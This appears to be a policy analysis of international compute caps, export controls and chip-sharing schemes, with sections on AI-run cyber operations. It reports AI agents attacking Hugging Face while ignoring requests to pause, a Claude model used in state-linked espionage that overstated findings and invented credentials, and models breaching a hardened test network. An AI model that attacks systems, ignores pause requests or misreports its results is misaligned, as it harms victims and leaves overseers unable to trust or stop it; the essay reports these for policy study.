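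The agents cooperated imperfectly, blocking each other's work, ignoring requests to pause and passing on bad instructions. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and think those agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were. Nobody ran the same operation with 70 or 7,000 agents to see how the number of agents affected the result.

A simple model suggests what running more agents might contribute. Once one agent finds a weakness, the others can use it, so the group needs only one discovery. If each agent has a 0.5% chance of making it, 700 agents have a 97% chance between them. If each has a 0.005% chance, 700 agents have a 3% chance and 70,000 have a 97% chance. A hundred times as many agents could therefore make discoveries that are a hundred times rarer, provided that the model can make them at all.

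### How many chips an operation needs

Each of the example state's 100,000 H100-equivalents can run about 20 copies of an efficient model, but the models in these incidents may be much larger. The price of a run gives an upper estimate of how many chips each agent used. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and OpenAI doesn't sell below cost, a $168 run used at most 84 chip-hours. Over 15.4 hours, that is about 5.5 chips per agent.

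| Operation | Agents at once | H100-equivalents at 20 agents per chip | H100-equivalents at 5.5 chips per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt on AISI's hardened network | 1 | under 1 | 5.5 |
| Ten attempts side by side | 10 | under 1 | 55 |
| An attack as large as the one on Hugging Face | 700 | 35 | 3,850 |
| Thirty attacks of that size together | 21,000 | 1,050 | 115,500 |

Even on the high estimate, the attack on Hugging Face would have taken less than 4% of the fleet for only a few days. Ten attempts, which raise the chance of success from 30% for a single attempt to 97%, take about 0.06% of the fleet.

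A cap on how many chips a state may hold does little to prevent operations of this kind. To rule out an attack by 700 agents, it would have to leave the state with fewer than 3,850 chips if each agent needs a lot of compute, or fewer than 35 if each needs little. No government would agree to either limit. Restricting which models the state may run matters much more, since the choice of model determined whether attacks on AISI's hardened network always succeeded or always failed.

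### Many targets in a short time

The argument changes if a state wants to attack a whole economy. So far there is only a small example of AI-run attacks on many targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, succeeding in only a few cases. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so operators had to check its results.

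Suppose the example state wanted to make ten attempts on each of 100,000 networks, with each attempt using as much compute as a median run on AISI's hardened network. On the high estimate, the million attempts would take 84 million chip-hours. Spread over a year, that would occupy about 9,600 chips, or a tenth of the state's fleet. To finish in one week, the state would need 500,000 chips, five times what it has.

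An attacker can exploit a newly public weakness only until each organisation installs the fix, and more chips let the attacker reach more targets in that time. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites a case from an Anthropic report in which a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu turned the public details of a browser fix into a working attack with eight hours of computation, for $20.40. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours, not days.

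A holdings cap would therefore limit mass campaigns to some degree. With all its chips, the example state could make ten attempts on each of 20,000 networks in a week. With half its chips, it could do this for only 10,000, but those could still include most of another country's utilities, hospitals and ministries. On the low estimate of compute per attempt, the state could attack all 100,000 networks in a week with under 5% of its chips.

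People may be a tighter limit than chips. If each of 100,000 targets needed five human decisions, as in a GTG-1002 campaign, each member of a 1,000-person staff would have to make 500 decisions within the week. More chips wouldn't loosen that limit, though better models would.

### Whether defence needs the scale

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* argues that a defender has to spend more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. On that view, a cap on inference would hurt defenders most, because they have to protect everything.

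More inference can make cyber operations more dangerous, but it also helps defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each time a model searches it, the model has a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw. After a defender has run 22 searches and fixed the flaws found, about 10 remain, and an attacker with the same model has a 65% chance of finding at least one on the first search. After 66 searches, the expected number of remaining flaws is about 0.1, so an attacker will usually find nothing, even with a hundred times as many searches as the defender. The defender's fixes also protect everybody who uses the program. But a better model may find flaws that the old one couldn't, so defenders would have to search again with each new generation.

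Anthropic committed more than $100 million to securing critical software when it announced Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If spent entirely on computing at $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would run about 5,700 chips for a year. That is a large programme, but it would use under 6% of the example fleet.

Running one copy of a model around the clock to monitor the networks of each of 100,000 organisations would take 876 million hours a year, about 57 times the 15.4 million hours needed for the attacker's million attempts. Defenders could reduce this by running an agent only to investigate suspicious events, if a system that uses less compute can detect them. These investigations may be short. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the strongest models came close to their best results on a defensive investigation within about 20 actions, while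 attackers' success kept rising with spending.

Large incidents can still be expensive to investigate. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing in six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, about the cost of 2,400 median runs on AISI's hardened network. They wanted to know why the agents acted as they did, a question that a company cleaning up after a break-in could mostly skip.

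Sustained defence therefore needs more inference than most attacks do. A holdings cap that made no allowance for cyber defence could expose countries more than it protected them.

### What could restrain a state's own operations

**Limits on which models a state may run** target the most important factor, model capability. An agreement could let states run only models that score below a set level on tests like AISI's, and inspectors could re-run samples of the work to check that no other models are running. But strong models already exist. AISI found that a leading open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, and anyone could then copy their weights.

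A model list would also be hard to enforce on small clusters. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could run about 1,700 attempts a year on a network like AISI's, at 84 chip-hours per attempt, if a model of that ability fits on them.

The result on the hardened network also bears on Barnett's condition that existing models must not be catastrophically dangerous. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks unaided. He warned against taking the AISI result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, though Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe, but simultaneous break-ins at thousands might come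 close to one, and no published test covers that.

**Early access for defenders** lets them use a new model before attackers get it. This head start is short. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026, and by 30 April AISI was reporting on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks is enough time to fix widely used software, but not enough for a hospital to replace an old system that nobody can patch. A state could also deny its rivals early access, or use its own access to attack them first, so an agreement would have to specify who gets the model and when.

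Norms apply to what a state does, however many chips it uses. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Spying like GTG-1002's falls mostly outside these norms. The Hugging Face attack is harder to judge, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking anyone until days later. States could agree that whoever hosts a large cluster must watch for such attacks, stop them and warn the victim. They would find this easier to accept than a ban on their own intelligence work.

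**Deterrence** depends on finding out who was responsible, which becomes more likely as an attacker hits more targets. If each intrusion has a 1% chance of being traced back, a campaign against 30 targets has a 26% chance of exposure, and one against 1,000 targets is almost certain to be exposed. Threats of sanctions or retaliation therefore deter mass campaigns better than small, quiet ones. They work badly against spying, which most governments do themselves, and a state that expects a war may not mind being caught.

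## What each kind of limit means for states that want inference capacity

Most states that would have to join an agreement have no frontier AI developer and want chips to run models that others trained. For example, a state with 10 million people and 10,000 H100-equivalents might want 100,000 for public services, industry and defence. The full fleet would draw 100 to 160 megawatts and run about 2 million copies of an efficient model, and its chips would cost about $3 billion.

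Governments already plan on this scale. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That November the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, or nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents per company. India started smaller in 2024, with a programme to offer at least 10,000 chips to local companies and researchers at subsidised prices.

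### The same state under four regimes

| Regime | What it may own | What it must open to inspection | What it can run | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap | Any number of chips | Every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents | Any permitted model, at any scale | Chips, and access to the best closed models |
| Holdings cap | Its allowance, perhaps the 10,000 it has | Chip counts, and searches for hidden sites | Any permitted model, on those chips | Consent to grow |
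| Use rule | Any number of chips | Records of the work, and samples to re-run | Approved models or purposes | Chips, and inspectors who judge its work fairly |
| No agreement | Whatever sellers will license | Whatever sellers ask to see | Anything it can get | The goodwill of sellers |

**A run cap** forbids almost nothing this state planned to do. The state would mostly want to adapt existing models to its own language and laws, and MIRI's draft agreement requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to adapt a model like Kimi K2.6 with about 52 billion tokens of training data, several times the length of the English Wikipedia. With approval, the state could train a new model with up to 10^24 FLOP or use up to 10^23 FLOP to adapt an existing one.

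Inspection is a larger burden. All 100,000 chips and any university cluster of more than sixteen chips would have to be in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access at first, and expect fewer inspections once chips have reliable monitoring built in.

The state would also remain behind in AI models for years, because new models trained under the cap would take that long to match the best older ones. Until then, it would have to run open-weight models or rent closed ones from countries that developed them before the cap.

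If states stop trusting the monitoring instruments, Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, they switch off or disconnect their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. A state that bought chips only to run models would then get no value from them, even though it had never trained a large model.

The effect of **a holdings cap** depends on how negotiators set the allowance. If they froze every state at its current level, this state would keep 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 200,000 copies. The United States hosts about 10.8 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, so the cap would make a ratio of roughly a thousand to one legally binding. A late buyer would have one small advantage because it could fill its allowance with the newest chips, which run more copies for the same FLOP/s.

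A freeze on chips would probably meet wider resistance than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, because many governments never wanted a bomb but nearly all want the services that chips provide. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a weapon before 1967, and India, which calls this discriminatory, has never signed.

In return, a holdings cap is the least intrusive regime for an honest state, since inspectors only count its chips.

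**A use rule** reverses that exchange, letting the state grow to 100,000 chips and beyond if it shows what it uses them for. An allocation rule would hardly affect the state, because it has little wish to put chips into making AI more capable and, under Dean and Larsen's illustration, could still use 20,000 for that purpose.

A use rule is difficult to apply to defence. If the state kept 5% of its chips in a closed military site, those 5,000 chips could run 100,000 copies, and no inspector would know what the copies were doing. An agreement could allow for this by giving each state a fixed number of uninspected chips, which would amount to a small cap on chip holdings within the use rule. The state's companies would also object, since inspectors from competing countries could learn about their products from the logs.

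### What sellers allow when there is no agreement

Without an agreement, the state's limits come from whoever sells it chips. At the end of 2026 that mostly means the US government.

A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for entities Washington has approved in advance.

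A ministry in Malaysia would therefore need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install in the same country without one, which seems to favour letting American firms build the data centre. But the day after the rule took effect, President Trump said that American companies building AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he gave no details of how he would enforce this and said he hadn't yet told his officials. He may not impose the tax, but if he did, Malaysia would lose the easier of its two routes to American chips.

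BIS (2026) says that it wants other countries to adopt American technology, and that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies and others from evading existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Until now they could do this fairly freely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

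Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, enough to run about 15,000 copies of the example model. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt.

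The rule still applies after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes. If the example state rented its spare capacity at night to a Chinese company, it might need US permission to use chips it had already paid for. Its data centres would also have to show suppliers who owns their customers. If the data centres refused, suppliers would have to treat the sale as needing a licence.

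So a state that signed no agreement would still be subject to a use rule that one government wrote without its consent. The rule could also come to cover more countries, because it has a mechanism for adding destinations.

The rule counts chips by user rather than by host, and that choice matters. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A holdings cap that counted only the chips on a state's own soil would miss that share.

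The United States has tried quotas as well. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and would have let most of them import about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, or 100,000 if they signed a security agreement with the United States. The example state could have imported half of what it wants, or all of it if it accepted American conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November rule formally repealed it. In January 2026, the United States set a proportional limit for China, allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 only up to half the quantity sold to American customers.

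American terms for third countries have changed three times in under two years, while a chip lasts about five years. These changes make it hard for a government to plan a chip fleet, even if each set of terms would have been tolerable by itself.

China can offer models more easily than chips. A state can download an open-weight Chinese model and keep it, whatever Beijing does later. Singh reports that Chinese developers worry that Washington could restrict or ban their open models. Other governments would still have the copies they had already downloaded, though the United States could make complying with the ban a condition of buying chips.

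### Owning chips or renting them

Whether renting or owning chips is cheaper for a state depends on how much it would use them. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 100,000 H100s around the clock costs about $1.75 billion a year, or $8.8 billion over five years. Buying them would cost $3 billion. If a data centre costs $10 million per megawatt and electricity $80 per megawatt-hour, the building adds about $1.6 billion and five years of power about $0.6 billion, for a total of roughly $5.2 billion before staff and repairs. But if the state needed the chips only half the time and could pay by the hour, renting would cost $4.4 billion over five years, which is cheaper than owning.

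Barnett favours renting for a different reason. Once chips have spread to many small buyers, they are harder to gather into monitored facilities. He suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and promote remote access through the cloud, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres while still letting many people use it.

This advice fits a hospital or a university better than it fits the example state. A single site with 100,000 chips draws more than ten times the power at which satellite images reliably reveal a data centre. Inspectors could track it about as easily as they could track a foreign cloud company's site of the same size. If the aim is to avoid scattered chips, one national facility would achieve it too. (Barnett would still have a political worry, because an agreement becomes harder to negotiate as AI development spreads to more countries.)

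A state that rents capacity also has to trust the countries that host its supplier, and in June 2026 the United States gave such states a reason for doubt. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models would be subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls applied to any location outside the United States and to all foreign persons, and that foreign governments were among those blocked. Fortune (2026) reported that the controls also covered Anthropic's own employees who weren't US citizens.

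Anthropic disabled both models that night for every customer, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company did this to ensure it complied, and that a US official confirmed the letter. The company may have done so partly because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

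This is a single case, and it concerned two closed models. A state that rented American chips to run an open-weight model would not have been affected. But customers lost access within hours, and the order made no exception for allies. The November rule has since shown that Washington also claims authority over rented chips.

How badly a withdrawal hurts depends on what the state has in its own hands:

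| Arrangement | What the state loses when a supplier withdraws |
|---|---|
| It rents access to a closed model | The model, at once |
| It rents chips abroad and runs an open-weight model | The capacity, at once, though it keeps the weights |
| It owns its chips and runs an open-weight model | Nothing at first, then about a fifth of the original fleet each year as chips wear out |
| It owns chips that need a remote check to work | Possibly everything, if someone can refuse the check |

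The third row assumes that chips last five years and that the fleet is evenly aged. One year after losing its supplier, the state would still have 80,000 chips, and after three years it would have 40,000. Owning chips gives the government time to find another supplier or negotiate, though the state still depends on suppliers because it can't make its own.

The fourth row matters because Barnett wants governments to require always-on location tracking in the next generation of chips, which would work only if they could prove where they were. He aims to stop smuggling and hidden sites. A state that owns its chips to avoid being cut off would lose much of that benefit unless the agreement settled who could switch a chip off, and why.

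The example state could sensibly own enough chips for its essential services and rent the rest. If hospitals, emergency services and defence needed 20,000 chips, the state could buy those and lose only less urgent work in a dispute. A holdings cap of 20,000 might then be tolerable if rented capacity didn't count towards it.

### What the United States and China have agreed since September

An agreement that protected such a state would almost certainly need both the United States and China, which have begun to talk. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to incidents, with another exchange by November. The Chinese State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is minor, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred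 term for AI in general.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the talks to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

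Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but doesn't specify them. It also says that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control.

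None of these reported results limits training runs, counts chips or covers third countries. Meanwhile, the dispute over chips is getting worse. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that export controls remained unresolved and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

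The talks could still help. Barnett recommends that the two governments start by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and information about what their AI systems can do. An incident channel is a modest step towards that, but a state that wants 100,000 chips by 2028 can't base its plans on it.

### Growth allowances

Negotiators who wanted a holdings cap would need to offer states like this one a way to grow. The simplest way is to let every state increase its holdings by the same percentage each year. At 25% a year, the example state would take about ten years to get from 10,000 chips to 100,000. At 50%, it would take nearly six. An equal percentage keeps the ratio between states unchanged. In the first year of a 25% allowance, the United States could add 2.7 million H100-equivalents and the example state 2,500.

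An equal chip allowance for each state treats latecomers much better. With 20,000 chips a year, the example state would reach its goal in four and a half years, while US capacity would grow by 0.2% a year. The AI Diffusion Rule is a precedent for a flat quota, though the quota applied only to countries in the rule's middle tier, and the rule was meant to protect an American lead.

Of the agreements AI safety researchers have proposed, the draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a growth allowance. It includes an optional limit on world chip production but doesn't divide the new chips between states.

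A growth allowance would let a state buy more chips in future years, but the states that granted it would also control the factories and the export licences. A right to buy 20,000 chips is of little use if nobody will sell them. One remedy would be to deliver several years' chips at the start and have inspectors seal them until the allowance rises. The buyer would then already have the chips, though it could break the seals if it decided to leave the agreement.

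### Shares by population or need

In the 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, proposed that national quotas for carbon emissions should converge on an equal amount per person. Dividing the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents the same way would give each country about 1,800 per million people.

| State or region | Approximate chips it hosts now | Equal share per person |
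|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.8 million | 630,000 |
| China | 1.5 million | 2.6 million |
| European Union | 750,000 | 820,000 |
| India | not estimated here | 2.7 million |
| The example state | 10,000 | 18,000 |

Under equal shares, the United States would have to give up about 94% of its computing power, which it would refuse to do. The European Union's computing power would barely change. The example state, which has 10 million people, would get less than a fifth of what it wants, so equal shares would leave even some states that have few chips today well short of their goals.

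Shares based on need sound fairer but are harder to set. A state could argue that it has few doctors, an old population or a long border to watch, and negotiators have no common measure for any of these. Every state would also have a reason to exaggerate its need.

A floor may be more practical. Any state could own up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the cap would restrict only those above that level. If fifty states used the whole amount, they would hold 5 million, a third of today's world total, but far fewer could spend the $3 billion that 100,000 would cost. The large powers would lose little by accepting the floor, and it would remove the strongest objection to a freeze. It would also leave every state with enough capacity for the cyber operations that a holdings cap can't prevent anyway.

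### A guaranteed supply of inference

An agreement could promise states the use of chips rather than the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition attract members with benefits such as security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and reserve sanctions for states that need more pressure. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would help poorer countries with computing power, among other things.

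The closest working model for a shared pool of chips is the bank of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. States can buy reactor fuel there if their usual supply fails for political reasons, which makes it easier for them to do without their own enrichment plants. A pool of chips would aim at the same result, but a reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and inference can't be stored. If the pool's hosts cut off the example state, the state's services would stop immediately.

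Having several suppliers helps only if no single government can stop them all. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of cutting the state off in any year. With one supplier, the chance of at least one cut-off in ten years is about 40%. With two independent suppliers that could each cover the whole need, the chance that both cut the state off in the same year at least once in ten years is about 2.5%. But if both run American chips, a single letter from the US government could stop them both, and the risk rises back towards 40%.

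The example state would also have little say in the pool's rules, because two other governments could amend the guarantee it relies on. The Executive Council in the draft agreement starts with the United States and China and could admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues keep the number of parties that must approve changes small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

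### Monitored facilities on the state's own soil

The most credible guarantee is probably for the state to own its chips, keep them in a declared facility at home and admit inspectors, which MIRI's draft already allows. No foreign government could then end the service from a distance, as long as the chips had no remote lock.

A lock would make enforcement easier. Aguirre's version, in which several governors must renew a chip's licence, shows the trade-off. Suppose each governor has a 5% chance of refusing in any year for reasons unrelated to cheating.

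| Rule for renewing licences | Chance that an honest state is cut off at least once in ten years |
|---|---|
| One governor decides | 40% |
| Two governors, and both must sign | 64% |
| Two governors, and either signature is enough | 2.5% |

If chips need signatures from both rival governors to keep running, a cheating state will find it hard to get approval, but a dispute involving either rival could also shut down an honest state's chips. If one signature is enough, an honest state is protected from such disputes, but a cheater with one loyal ally can keep running its chips too. Negotiators could instead let chips run unless both governors, or a majority of a larger panel, vote to stop them. That would protect a small state from one hostile power but not from a deal between the two largest.

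Without any lock, the other members would rely on inspectors and on the time a training run takes. If the example state expelled the inspectors and turned its 100,000 chips to training, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days and one of 10^27 about 290 days. A month is a short time to organise sanctions, though the other members would know to start as soon as the inspectors were expelled.
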